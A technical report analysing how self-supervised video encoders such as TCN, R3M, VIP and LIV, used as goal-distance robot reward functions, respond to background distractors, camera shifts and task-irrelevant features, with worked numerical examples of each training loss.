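# Distractor sensitivity of self-supervised video encoders used as robot reward functions

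## How a video encoder becomes a reward, and how a distractor enters it

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. After each step the robot receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. In a simulator the reward is easy to write because the program has the position of every object. The reward could be minus the distance between a cup and a shelf, for example. A real kitchen doesn't supply these positions, and Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, call this a key unsolved problem for robots that rely on pretrained vision. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, give the example of pouring, where someone would have to label in each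 frame whether the hand touches the container, how far the container tilts and how much liquid the cup already holds.

Image-based rewards need only a camera and a photograph of the finished task. The robot earns more reward as its camera view comes to look more like the photograph. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) points out that comparing the two images pixel by pixel works badly, because nearly identical arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. The paper instead used an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and rewarded the robot for reducing the distance between the embeddings of the two images. In its experiments, plain straight-line distance worked better than giving some numbers in the list more weight than others.

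These encoders learned from video without anyone judging which behaviour was better. They are called self-supervised because their training signal comes mostly from the order of the frames, though some also use captions. Frame order doesn't indicate that the drawer matters to the task and the wallpaper doesn't. The embedding can therefore encode both, and a reward computed from it then changes when either changes.

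### The goal-distance reward

Write o for the robot's current image, g for the goal image and φ for the encoder. In the VIP paper, Ma and colleagues measure closeness to the goal as

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line (L2) distance. S is zero when the two embeddings coincide and falls below zero as they move apart. The reward for a single step is the change in S:

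R = S(o_{t+1}; g) − S(o_t; g)

A step that shortens the distance from 5 to 4 earns 1, and a step back costs 1.

Ma and colleagues also split the reward R into two parts. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The first part, (1 − γ)S(o_{t+1}; g), is a small reward for being close to the goal. The second part, γS(o_{t+1}; g) − S(o_t; g), is a reward for getting closer. It is an instance of reward shaping, a kind of bonus that speeds up learning without changing the best policy.

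The goal often comes from more than one picture. For their real-robot tasks, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all ten to twenty demonstrations per task. They also froze the encoder while the robot learned, so any sensitivity to wallpaper that it acquired in pre-training stays in the reward. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) also takes its goals from the successful endpoints of demonstrations, and encodes them with the robot policy's own visual encoder.

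Four encoders recur in this literature, and their makers did not all intend them as rewards.

- Sermanet and colleagues proposed TCN (time-contrastive networks) as a reward, which rises as each robot frame's embedding approaches that of the matching frame in a human demonstration.
- Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, offered R3M as a frozen perception module, something that feeds a policy its view of the scene.
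- Ma and colleagues designed VIP (value-implicit pre-training) to serve as both policy input and reward.
- Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, extended VIP to goals stated in words, again for both uses.

Other researchers used R3M as a reward, which it was not built to be. Ma and colleagues used it as a baseline for VIP, and Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used it in an optimal transport reward, which matches a whole robot video to an expert's. Poor results as a reward therefore don't mean that R3M fails at its intended purpose. However, Nair and colleagues hoped for a compact embedding without irrelevant features, and they gave backgrounds as an example of such features.

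### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is anything visible in the scene that can vary without changing how well the robot is doing the task. Its effect on the reward depends largely on when it changes and on whether the robot can change it.

Static clutter, such as a fruit bowl at the edge of the table, stays in place while the robot works. Any trouble it causes comes from its absence in the goal image. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), a benchmark that adds random backgrounds, object colours and camera poses to simulated control tasks, has a static setting in which these change only between episodes (attempts at the task). Tian and colleagues built a cluttered table for a simulated robot arm. It holds cubes and rectangular blocks in red, green and the same blue as the goal region, and the simulated person wants the arm to push just the rectangular blocks, together, into that region.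 Colour is a pure distractor here, but an encoder should not ignore the cubes entirely, because the person's reward also subtracts a tenth of the distance they have moved.

Other distractors change during the attempt: somebody walks past, a television plays, a cloud crosses the sun. When the robot's actions neither cause nor affect the change, it is exogenous noise. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) gives the formal version. The hidden state of the world is a pair (s, ξ), with s for the task and ξ for the noise, and the probability of the next state factors as

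p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

so that the action a has no influence on ξ. By definition the noise has no influence on the reward either. That holds where the simulator supplies the reward and the distractor merely makes the scene harder to read. It stops holding once the reward itself comes out of the camera image, because ξ is then inside the reward. Findings about how well learning agents cope with a distracting background therefore do not carry over directly to image-based rewards.

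A shift in camera or lighting alters much of the image at once, even though the objects stay where they are. *RARM* (2026) tests four such changes separately by editing the frames of one successful real-robot run: synthetic glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the picture, and a perspective warp that imitates a misaligned camera. Its own reward model's progress estimates stayed near the ideal straight line in all four. Other models do worse. In *MARVL* (2026), an untuned vision-language reward fluctuated drastically when the camera switched viewpoint every five steps along a perfect run. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the same problem, that robotic reward predictions can change with viewpoint even when the state of the task has not.

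The direction of the error is also hard to predict. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a camera-zoom test of two earlier reward models, VIPER and Diffusion Reward. The zoom lowered VIPER's reward and raised Diffusion Reward's across much of the same episode. These camera experiments make it likely that the problem is general, but none of them tested TCN, R3M, VIP or LIV, so they don't show how large it is in those four encoders.

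The robot's own arm is hard to classify as a distractor. It can fill much of the image, but it moves with every action, so it is not exogenous noise. A goal image from the end of a demonstration shows the arm in its final pose, and the arm can often reach that pose without having moved the drawer. Yet the arm's pose is still relevant to the task. In FrankaKitchen, the simulated kitchen in which Ma and colleagues tested VIP, even the hand-written reward has a term for the arm's pose and a bonus for approaching the object. A reward that tracks the arm is useful as the arm approaches the drawer, but it misleads if it keeps rewarding the arm for being there when the drawer hasn't moved.

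### Two different failures

A learned reward can respond to things that do not matter, or it can fail to respond to things that do. People often run these complaints together. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, keep them apart as two requirements: a robot's representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task, and it should not capture irrelevant ones. They then put both into one score for how well the robot's representation φ_R fits the person's, φ_H. In slightly simplified notation it is

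ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over situations, and F is the best linear map from the robot's representation to the person's. If the robot's representation lacks something the person cares about, no F can recover it and the squared error stays large. The final term adds a penalty of λ for each dimension, because a smaller representation should have less room for irrelevant information. The number of dimensions seems a rough proxy for this, since Tian and colleagues compared encoders with the same 32-number embedding in X-Magical, a toy world of pushing tasks, and the resulting rewards still behaved very differently.

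One of those tasks is a clear example of a reward that fails to capture what matters to the person. The robot pushes an object to a goal region, and the person wants both robot and object to stay out of an off-limits zone. The ground-truth reward, which represents what the person wants, is the negative of the object's distance from the goal, minus 2 whenever the object comes too close to the zone. Tian and colleagues tested a goal-distance reward whose encoder they had trained by temporal cycle consistency (TCC), a self-supervised method that aligns frames across videos of one task and is distinct from TCN. It gave high rewards to runs that made progress towards the goal but broke the person's rule on the way, an error that removing distractors from the scene would not fix.

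The same study's direct reward model, a network trained on preference rankings to output a reward from an image, shows signs of the opposite failure. Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image contributed most to its embedding. After 150 rankings, these were irrelevant areas such as the robot arm and the background. After 300, the objects contributed somewhat more, though the arm still contributed a lot. These maps indicate where the embedding gets its information, but they do not measure how much the reward would change if the background changed. They do suggest that training on human feedback alone does not guarantee that a reward model will ignore distractors.

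A reward can fail by reacting to distractors or by ignoring changes that matter to the task, and a test for one failure can miss the other. A reward that returned the same number for every image would be robust to camera shifts but useless. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) trains robot policies on two kinds of altered image, which would also suit rewards. In a task-preserving image, software removes the distractors and pastes a new background behind the relevant objects. A task-altering image changes task-relevant content but keeps the same kind of target object. A sound reward should change under task-altering edits but not under task-preserving ones.

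Stronger models can still miss relevant events. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows a run in which a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the reference score for the task state drops back to zero. The progress estimates of two general-purpose vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, kept rising, and Opus's reached full progress. Among the specialised evaluators, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero. This is a single run, and these models judge progress from video rather than by distance to a goal embedding, but the mistake is the same type.

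### A two-part distance

Suppose the difference between the current embedding and the goal embedding has a task part of length 4 and a distractor part of length 3, at right angles to each other. A goal-distance reward uses the length of the whole difference, so the distractor increases the distance from 4 to √(16 + 9) = 5. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) instead builds a learner around a comparable split, with one component that fully determines the reward and another that holds no information about it.

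If the distractor vanishes while the robot does nothing useful, the distance falls from 5 to 4 and the robot receives a reward of 1.00. If the distractor stays and the robot makes real progress, cutting the task part from 4 to 3, the distance falls to √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24 and the reward is only 0.76. Without the mismatch, the same progress would have received 1.00.

The distractor reduces the reward for progress more as the robot nears the goal. With the distractor part fixed at 3, lowering the task part from 4 to 0 in steps of 1 earns rewards of 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. The last step, in which the drawer shuts, earns about a fifth as much as the first. If the distractor disappeared just before that step, with the task part at 1, the robot would receive 2.16.

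Real embeddings need not split at right angles. If the two parts stand at 120 degrees, for instance, the starting distance is √13 ≈ 3.61, and removing the distractor raises it to 4, so the robot loses 0.39 for something it did not do. The form of the reward matters too. TCN's reward for a robot embedding w and a demonstration embedding v is

R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

where α and β are weights and γ is here just a small constant. Under the squared term, parts at right angles simply add. A move from 4 to 3 improves the squared distance by 7 with or without the distractor, so there is no markdown, though a distractor of 3 that vanishes still brings in 9. Sermanet and colleagues included the square-root term to take over once the embeddings are very close and to fine-tune the end of the motion. A lasting mismatch keeps the embeddings apart and could prevent that handover.

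One remedy is to measure only along the task direction, which in the example means keeping the 4 and discarding the 3. *MARVL* does something close to this with CLIP, a general-purpose model that embeds images and text together. On perfect runs, the raw CLIP reward often fell as the robot approached the goal, while the projected reward rose steadily. This remedy requires knowing or estimating the task direction.

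### When a distractor cancels

Many irrelevant things do no harm, because the distance depends only on the difference φ(o) − φ(g), and anything that contributes equally to both embeddings cancels. If a fruit bowl adds 3 to both the current and the goal embedding, the distractor part of the difference is 0, the distance is 4, and a unit of progress gets the full reward of 1.00. This is a good reason to photograph the goal in the robot's own workspace with the robot's own camera. Ma and colleagues note that they tested VIP only with goal images from the same domain as the task, where static clutter is most likely to cancel.

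The argument assumes that the bowl adds its share independently of everything else, which a neural network does not guarantee. A bowl that half hides the drawer handle will probably change how the encoder represents the handle. The argument also assumes subtraction, but LIV uses a weighted cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. If the goal embedding is (1, 0) and the starting embedding is (0, 1), their cosine is 0, and reaching the goal raises it to 1. If a shared distractor adds a third number, 3, to both embeddings, the starting cosine becomes 9/10. The goal still scores highest, but reaching it now raises the cosine by only 0.1, a tenth of the original gain. The weighting in Ma and colleagues' LIV formula multiplies every similarity by the same factor, so it would not restore the proportion.

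Cancellation can also happen over time. Add up the step-by-step rewards of an episode without discounting, and the closeness of every intermediate frame appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

Σ R = S(o_T; g) − S(o_0; g)

the closeness of the last frame minus that of the first. Somebody who walks through the shot and leaves costs the robot on entry exactly what their departure pays back. With a task part of 4 and a passing distractor of 3, the distance goes from 4 to 5 and back to 4, and the robot receives −1.00 and then +1.00. If a lamp comes on and stays on, the −1.00 remains in the total.

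The reward lost when a distractor enters is fully recovered when it leaves only if rewards are summed over the whole episode without discounting. With γ at 0.98 and a distractor that stays for twenty steps, its departure restores 67% of the reward its arrival removed. The recovery is incomplete because the reward for being close, (1 − γ)S, applies on every frame, including those the distractor spoils. Some training methods don't sum the rewards at all. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues used reward-weighted regression, in which the policy imitates recorded steps, weighting each step in proportion to exp(τR), where τ is a temperature setting. A recorded step in which a shadow happens to leave the picture gets extra weight, and no later step takes that weight away.

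Distractors affect planning differently. In simulation, Ma and colleagues had a planner propose 32 action sequences at a time, each 12 steps long, and effectively scored each one by the embedding distance at its last frame. A television in the background would add the same distractor part to all 32 embeddings, so if the distractor and task parts are at right angles, the sequence with the most task progress would still score best. The arm ends up somewhere different in each sequence, so a distractor part that comes from the arm can change which sequence scores best. By this reasoning, the robot's own body is a more dangerous distractor for a planner than the television.

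Cancellation over time removes the effect of temporary mistakes as well as temporary distractors. If the robot pushes an object through the off-limits zone and out the other side, a total reward that depends only on the first and last frames does not reflect the detour, even if the encoder represents the zone perfectly. When the route matters, the reward must also depend on the frames in between.

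### Spearman correlation

Embedding distances come on an arbitrary scale, so a direct comparison with the ground-truth reward means little. Tian and colleagues therefore use Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two orderings. Rank the frames of a video by ground-truth reward, rank them again by the learned reward, and take the difference d between each frame's two ranks. With n frames and no ties,

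ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 a complete reversal. Tian and colleagues average ρ over 100 videos.

The two-part example shows how distractors affect this measure. Suppose a video has five frames in which the task part falls from 4 to 0 in equal steps, the ground-truth reward is the negative of the task part, and the learned reward is S.

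| Distractor part | Distance to goal, frame by frame | Spearman correlation | Sum of step-by-step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 4.00 |
| 3 in every frame | 5, 4.24, 3.61, 3.16, 3 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 in the third frame only | 4, 3, 3.61, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 4.00 |
| 5 from the fourth frame on | 4, 3, 2, 5.10, 5 | −0.5 | −1.00 |

A constant mismatch halves the robot's total reward but leaves the correlation perfect, while a passing distractor lowers the correlation but doesn't change the undiscounted total. Only the large, lasting distractor reduces both. The correlation can therefore be high even when the reward is badly diluted. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a distractor is the cause, because an encoder that misses the person's preference will also put frames in the wrong order.

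Ma and colleagues used R², which measures how well a straight line fits two sets of rewards, to compare VIP's rewards with FrankaKitchen's hand-written ones. Their figures for VIP are therefore not on the same scale as the Spearman figures that Tian and colleagues report for R3M.

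## What the training objectives of TCN, R3M, VIP and LIV make an encoder keep

Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, which is a number that falls as the embeddings fit some rule better. The encoder therefore tends to keep an image feature if encoding it lowers the loss, and to drop it if encoding it raises the loss. A feature that doesn't affect the loss can stay in the embedding by accident. None of the four losses has a term for task relevance, so whether the encoder keeps a distractor such as wallpaper depends on which frames each loss compares.

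| Encoder | Training videos | Frames drawn together | Frames pushed apart | Use of captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, multi-view | Two cameras on one task | Same instant, different cameras | Same video, different time | None |
| TCN, single-view | One camera's view at a time | Up to 0.2 seconds apart | Same video, further apart | None |
| R3M | Ego4D | A frame and a later one | A still later frame, and a frame from another clip | Score for whether a change fits the caption |
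| VIP | Ego4D | First and last frame of a clip | Frames in between, indirectly | None |
| LIV | EpicKitchen | As VIP | As VIP | Match between last frame and caption |

Ego4D and EpicKitchen are large collections of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint during everyday tasks.

### TCN: what two cameras have in common

Sermanet and colleagues trained a separate TCN for each task. For pouring, they used two smartphones to record 133 training sequences of about five seconds each, or about eleven minutes in total. One phone filmed from the pourer's point of view, and the other moved freely around the scene. They started with a network trained to classify images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so it already had features for many things besides cups.

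The loss works on three frames at a time: an anchor a, a positive p that should be close to it, and a negative n that should be far away. With f(x) for the embedding of frame x, a list of 32 numbers, the rule is

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where α is a safety margin, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2. The loss is the amount by which a triplet misses this target, or zero if it meets it. In the multi-view version the positive is the same instant on the other phone, and the negative is another moment of the same video.

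In a simple example, an embedding has two numbers, one for how full the cup is and one for the wall behind it. The anchor and positive show the same cup at the same moment, but the phones filming them face different walls, so the second number differs by 0.6. The negative comes from the anchor's phone a little later, when the wall is the same but the cup is fuller, so only the first number differs, by 0.5. The squared distance from the anchor is 0.36 to the positive and 0.25 to the negative. With a margin of 0.20, the triplet loss is 0.36 + 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.31. If training shrinks the wall number to zero, the distance to the positive also drops to zero, and so does the loss, because the distance to the negative is larger than the margin.

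TCN's multi-view loss removes whatever differs between the cameras at a single moment. Sermanet and colleagues list these differences as viewpoint, scale, occlusion, motion blur, lighting and background. What the loss removes depends on the footage, though, because it can't penalise sensitivity to a camera angle that neither phone filmed from.

It does nothing against a distractor that both phones record. If a lamp comes on behind the cup halfway through, both views change together, and the lamp separates earlier frames from later ones just as well as the liquid does, so the loss rewards the encoder for keeping the lamp. Repetition protects TCN here, because a lamp in one sequence helps with only a few triplets, while hands and liquid move in all 133 sequences.

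In the single-view version of TCN, the positive comes from the same camera, within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative lies outside a window twice as wide. The wall is identical in all three frames, so it adds nothing to the anchor's distance from the positive or the negative. The loss doesn't train the encoder to discard the wall or to encode it, so features of the wall may remain from the ImageNet training. Any that remain won't cancel in the TCN reward if the human demonstration was filmed in another room.

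Sermanet and colleagues trained both versions on the same recordings, then tested each by matching every frame of one pouring video to its nearest neighbour in another. The multi-view encoder's matches were off by 18.8% of the video on average and the single-view encoder's by 25.8%, compared with 28.1% for random choice. A real robot poured with consistent success after ten rounds of practice using the multi-view reward, but it did not learn the task using the single-view reward. These results fit the argument about walls but don't isolate that effect, because a second viewpoint also changes how the encoder represents hands and cups.

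Both versions of TCN train the encoder to preserve the arm's pose. Because frames a moment apart look alike, Sermanet and colleagues expect the network to distinguish them by the liquid level or by the pose of hands and objects. They also found it important to add about 20 minutes of robot-arm video so that the encoder could match a robot's pouring to a person's.

### R3M: time, captions and a price on every number

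Nair and colleagues trained R3M on captioned clips from Ego4D, which holds more than 3,500 hours of video from over 70 locations. Each training step uses 16 clips and five frames per clip: one from the first fifth, one from the last fifth, and three others in order. Call the embeddings of those three z_i, z_j and z_k, from earliest to latest, and let z′ be the embedding of a frame from a different clip. The time-contrastive loss for one clip is

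L_time = −log [ e^{S(z_i, z_j)} / ( e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z′)} ) ]

where S is minus the straight-line distance. The fraction is the probability of picking frame j as the companion of frame i out of the three candidates, if closer frames are likelier picks. It is a third when all three are equally far away, and the loss is then about 1.10.

Because the loss includes a frame from another clip, the encoder can lower it by encoding the background. Suppose frame j is at distance 1 from frame i, frame k is at distance 2, and a frame from a different kitchen is also at distance 1. The fraction is then 0.42 and the loss is 0.86. If the encoder also encodes which kitchen a frame shows, and this moves the other kitchen's frame to distance 4, the distances within the clip don't change because all of its frames show the same kitchen. The fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls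 to 0.35.

So this term favours keeping the static background, although Nair and colleagues hoped the encoder would leave backgrounds out. TCN's loss never favours the background, because TCN takes its negatives from the same video. This may affect the reward only slightly where a static background cancels out, but an encoder that distinguishes kitchens well will probably also respond when someone redecorates a kitchen or opens the blinds.

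Random cropping does little to teach R3M's encoder to ignore small camera shifts, which is often its purpose, because Nair et al. crop all frames of a clip identically. If they cropped each frame separately, two frames from the same clip would show shifted views of one scene, and the loss would penalise any sensitivity to the shift. With a shared crop, the framing is constant within a clip, so the loss does not push the encoder to discard it.

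The second term brings in the caption l:

L_language = −log [ e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)} / ( e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)} + e^{G(z_0, z_i, l)} + e^{G(z′_0, z′_j, l)} ) ]

G is a small additional network that takes the first frame's embedding z_0, a later frame's embedding and the caption, and scores whether the change between the frames completes what the caption describes. Primes again mark frames from another clip. The loss falls when later frames score higher than earlier ones and when the captioned video scores higher than another clip. If the caption is about putting an apple on a plate, embeddings that record where the apple and the plate are help G score the frames.

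This is task information that frame order alone does not supply. However, the language term can ensure that the apple is in the embedding without making it affect a goal-distance reward more than the wallpaper does. G can detect the apple even if it takes up a tiny share of the embedding, whereas the reward does not use G and measures the distance between whole embeddings. Backgrounds that fit the caption, such as a chopping board for chopping, can also lower the loss.

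The remaining terms put a price on the size of the embedding. The complete loss is

L = λ₁L_time + λ₂L_language + λ₃‖z‖₁ + λ₄‖z‖₂

where the λs are weights, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the embedding and ‖z‖₂ is its length. The ‖z‖₁ term pushes numbers to zero unless they lower the other terms by more than they cost. That removes features of little use to the loss, which need not be the ones of little use to the task. Kitchen identity cut the loss by more than half in the example above, so it could easily pay for itself.

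Nair and colleagues retrained R3M, removing one component at a time, and measured how often policies that imitated demonstrations succeeded. The full version averaged 62.4%. Removing captions lowered success the most, to 53.2%, compared with 59.4% without the ‖z‖₁ penalty and 60.4% without cropping. But unlike a fixed distance, a policy can learn to ignore parts of its input, so these results don't show whether captions made the distances less sensitive to distractors.

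### VIP: distance as a count of remaining frames

VIP uses Ego4D without the captions. Ma and colleagues treat each clip as a person's attempt to reach its last frame, the goal g, and assign a reward of −1 to every frame before the goal and 0 to the goal itself. The value of a frame is the total discounted reward from there on. For a frame n steps from the goal this is

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{n−1}) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

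Value is a discounted count of the frames left. With γ at 0.98, a frame 10 steps away has a value of −9.1, and a frame 50 steps away has a value of −31.8.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would next search for the best actions, but a video does not record which muscles the person moved. Ma and colleagues first write the problem as if the actions were known, maximising the person's expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the behaviour in the videos. They then switch to the dual of that problem, an equivalent formulation in which the unknown is the value function instead of the policy. If the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome, the dual contains no actions, and pairs of consecutive frames are enough to solve it.

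The last step is to do without a separate value network. Ma and colleagues let S, the closeness measure in VIP's reward, stand in for V. Writing d(o) for the embedding distance to the goal, o_first for the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ for two consecutive frames in it, the loss is

L = (1 − γ) · mean d(o_first) + log mean e^{1 + γd(o′) − d(o)}

The VIP paper prints the two distances in the exponent with the opposite signs to those used here. This report follows the LIV paper's restatement, which agrees with the derivation.

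Minimizing the first term moves the embedding of the clip's first frame towards that of its last. The second term becomes large when a step fails to bring the embedding closer to the goal. If each distance equals the discounted count of steps to the goal, then d(o) = 1 + γd(o′) at every step, and every exponent in the second term is zero.

Flicker in the distance to the goal raises the VIP loss sharply. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, if the distance falls by 1 per step, both exponents over two steps are 0, and so is the second term. If a reflection adds 3 to the distance for one frame, the distance rises by 2 and then falls by 4. The exponents become 3 and −3, and the second term rises to about 2.3. Because of the exponential, the step away from the goal raises the loss far more than the return lowers it. VIP training should therefore remove things that come and go quickly from the encoding.

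VIP's loss measures distances only between frames of the same clip, so a static background has no effect on it. Unlike R3M, VIP does not compare these frames with one from another video, so its loss does not directly train the encoder to distinguish one kitchen from another.

Distractors that change slowly and steadily are a problem because VIP trains only on the time remaining in a video, which they predict as well as task progress does. In a video where a drawer closes at an even pace while a patch of sunlight moves across the floor, an encoder that registers only the drawer and one that registers only the sunlight can produce exactly the same distance to the goal in every frame. Their losses are then equal, but they behave differently once a robot uses them. If the robot stands still for an hour, the sunlight encoder will still reward it as the sunlight moves.

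The way Ma and colleagues sample clips adds to this. A clip can be any stretch of a video, and its last frame becomes the goal whether or not the person has finished what they were doing. The goal is everything visible in that frame, including where the hands were and where the camera pointed. In first-person video, the camera also moves with the wearer's head, so in many clips the encoder could learn to use leaning in towards the work as a cue for how much time has passed.

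Ma and colleagues show that VIP's distances fall more smoothly than R3M's along videos of people and robots doing tasks. This helps because a robot can get stuck wherever the reward dips. But smoothness is not evidence that the distance tracks the task, because a distance that tracked only the changing sunlight would also fall smoothly along a successful video.

### LIV: a caption for the last frame

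LIV keeps the VIP loss for images and adds a term for text. Ma and colleagues began with the weights of CLIP and trained on EpicKitchen, which has 90,000 video segments, 20 million frames and 20,000 distinct captions. A second encoder ψ turns the caption l into an embedding of the same size as an image's. With C for cosine similarity, g for a clip's last frame and g′ for the last frames in the whole training batch, the new term is

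L_text = −log [ e^{C(φ(g), ψ(l))} / mean e^{C(φ(g′), ψ(l))} ]

LIV's image-text loss falls when the embedding of a clip's last frame is closer to the embedding of the clip's caption than the embeddings of other clips' last frames are. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions in the same way.

The two halves are closer relatives than they look. Ma and colleagues start from a version of the VIP loss in which the goal is a caption, with similarity S in place of minus the distance, and apply it to a degenerate video that just repeats its last frame. The current frame and the next are then the same, so the exponent S + 1 − γS becomes (1 − γ)S + 1. The loss turns into

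−(1 − γ)S(g; l) + log mean e^{(1 − γ)S(g′; l)} + 1

LIV defines S as C/(1 − γ), so this equals L_text plus 1. Ma and colleagues therefore weight the two terms equally, and they report that this worked in all their environments without tuning.

LIV's text term discourages the encoder from keeping distractors, because anything in the last frame's embedding that the caption can't predict lowers its similarity to the caption's embedding. Suppose the image embedding is (1, 1), where the first number represents the closed drawer and the second the wallpaper, and the caption's embedding is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, and dropping the wallpaper raises it to 1. LIV's loss is the only one of the four in which a caption acts directly on the similarity that later serves as the reward.

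The text term has a limited benefit because only the last frame gets a caption. The earlier frames depend on the VIP term, so the encoder can still keep information about sunlight in them. A background that the caption predicts, such as a sink for washing up, also still improves the match between the last frame and its caption. Fine-tuning with only one of the two terms caused other problems. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned LIV on demonstrations from a simulated kitchen with only the text term, the last frame and its caption landed on almost the same point, but the similarity of the earlier frames became erratic. In experiments that started from CLIP, fine-tuning with either term alone reduced the success of policies in that kitchen, where training data were scarce.

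### DecisionNCE and preferences that nobody expressed

Captions name objects and actions. They seldom mention how a person wants the action done or what must stay undisturbed, because their writers were describing a video and had no reason to list everything that didn't happen. *DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extracts more from the same captions by using a loss from preference learning, though it doesn't train on human preferences.

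The loss builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns total rewards into the probability that a person prefers one video segment, σ⁺, to another, σ⁻:

P(σ⁺ preferred to σ⁻) = e^{R(σ⁺)} / ( e^{R(σ⁺)} + e^{R(σ⁻)} )

Preference labels normally come from a person who watches two segments and picks one. DecisionNCE instead uses captions, treating a segment as preferred under its own caption and segments with other captions as rejected. Li and colleagues call these implicit preferences. Their example is that a video of someone opening a microwave is plainly a poor match for an instruction to close it.

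DecisionNCE gives two forms of the reward. In DecisionNCE-P, the total for a segment is C(φ(end), ψ(l)) − C(φ(start), ψ(l)), the gain in similarity to the caption from the segment's first frame to its last. In DecisionNCE-T, it is C(φ(end) − φ(start), ψ(l)), which compares the caption with the direction in which the embedding moved. Segments start and end at random points, so some cover a brief movement and others most of a task.

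DecisionNCE-T has an advantage with static backgrounds, which can cancel when it subtracts one frame's embedding from another's, before it compares the result with the caption. Changes that regularly accompany an action, such as a hand reaching out or a head turning, remain in the difference, and encoding them can lower the loss.

DecisionNCE's preference labels do not compare two ways of doing the same task. In the pushing task with an off-limits zone that Tian and colleagues used, two videos might both deserve the caption "push the object to the goal", though one cuts through the zone. A person would rank the video that avoids the zone higher, and an encoder could learn from enough such rankings that the zone matters. DecisionNCE treats each video only as the preferred match for its own caption, so no label ranks one video above the other for its route or marks two videos as equally good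 despite different wallpaper. An encoder can learn from a Bradley–Terry loss only what the labels contain, and these labels contain the pairing of videos with captions, the same information that LIV's text term uses.

### A world with two bits

The sunlight example relied on two features that happen to change together. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) constructs a small world where this problem can be worked out exactly.

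The world has a true state s and an exogenous noise variable ξ, each set at random to 0 or 1 at the start. The robot takes one action, also 0 or 1. If the action equals s, the state flips; otherwise it stays the same. The noise flips regardless. The robot receives a reward of 1 for leaving the state unchanged, so it needs the value of s to choose correctly. In the training videos, the demonstrator always takes the action that flips the state, so both bits flip in every video.

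The two candidate encoders each output a single bit, which records s in one and ξ in the other. In this example, the time-contrastive loss is computed from pairs of images. In half of the pairs, the second image follows the first in the same video, and in the other half it comes from a different video. A classifier receives only the encoder's outputs for the two images and estimates the probability that they come from the same video. The loss is the mean squared error of this estimate.

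With the encoder that registers s, the bit flips in all real pairs and in half of the fakes. A flip therefore occurs in three quarters of all pairs, and two thirds of those are real, so the best estimate after a flip is 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9. Without a flip, the pair is certainly fake, so the error is zero. The overall loss is 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/6. The calculation is the same for the encoder that registers ξ, so its loss is also 1/6.

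| What the encoder registers | Expected change in real pairs | Expected change in fake pairs | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.250 |
| True state only | 100% | 50% | 0.167 |
| Noise only | 100% | 50% | 0.167 |
| Both | 100% | 25% | 0.100 |

Misra and colleagues prove the tie by showing that swapping s and ξ in the formula leaves the loss unchanged. More video would not break the tie. If the trained encoder keeps the noise, the robot has to guess, and it earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. The last row of the table extends the same arithmetic to a two-bit encoder, which has room for both bits and achieves a lower loss by keeping both.

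Forward prediction can do better. Here the encoder's output has to support a prediction of the entire next image, and the image is more than two bits. Besides exact readings of s and ξ it contains m noisy copies, each correct 80% of the time: l of them copy ξ, and the other m − l copy s. An encoder that registers s predicts the copies of s as well as anyone could but has to guess everything that comes from ξ. Its loss above the unavoidable minimum is

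ln 2 + 0.193 · l

and for the encoder that registers ξ it is

ln 2 + 0.193 · (m − l)

With ten copies, two of them from the noise, the loss is 1.08 for encoding the true state and 2.24 for encoding the noise, so training favors the true state. With eight copies from the noise, the two losses swap. In general, when l of the m copies come from the noise, the true state has the lower loss only if l is less than m/2. Forward prediction therefore also favors features by how much of the image they explain, regardless of their relevance to the task. It works when the part of the scene that matters for the task also takes up the most space in the image.

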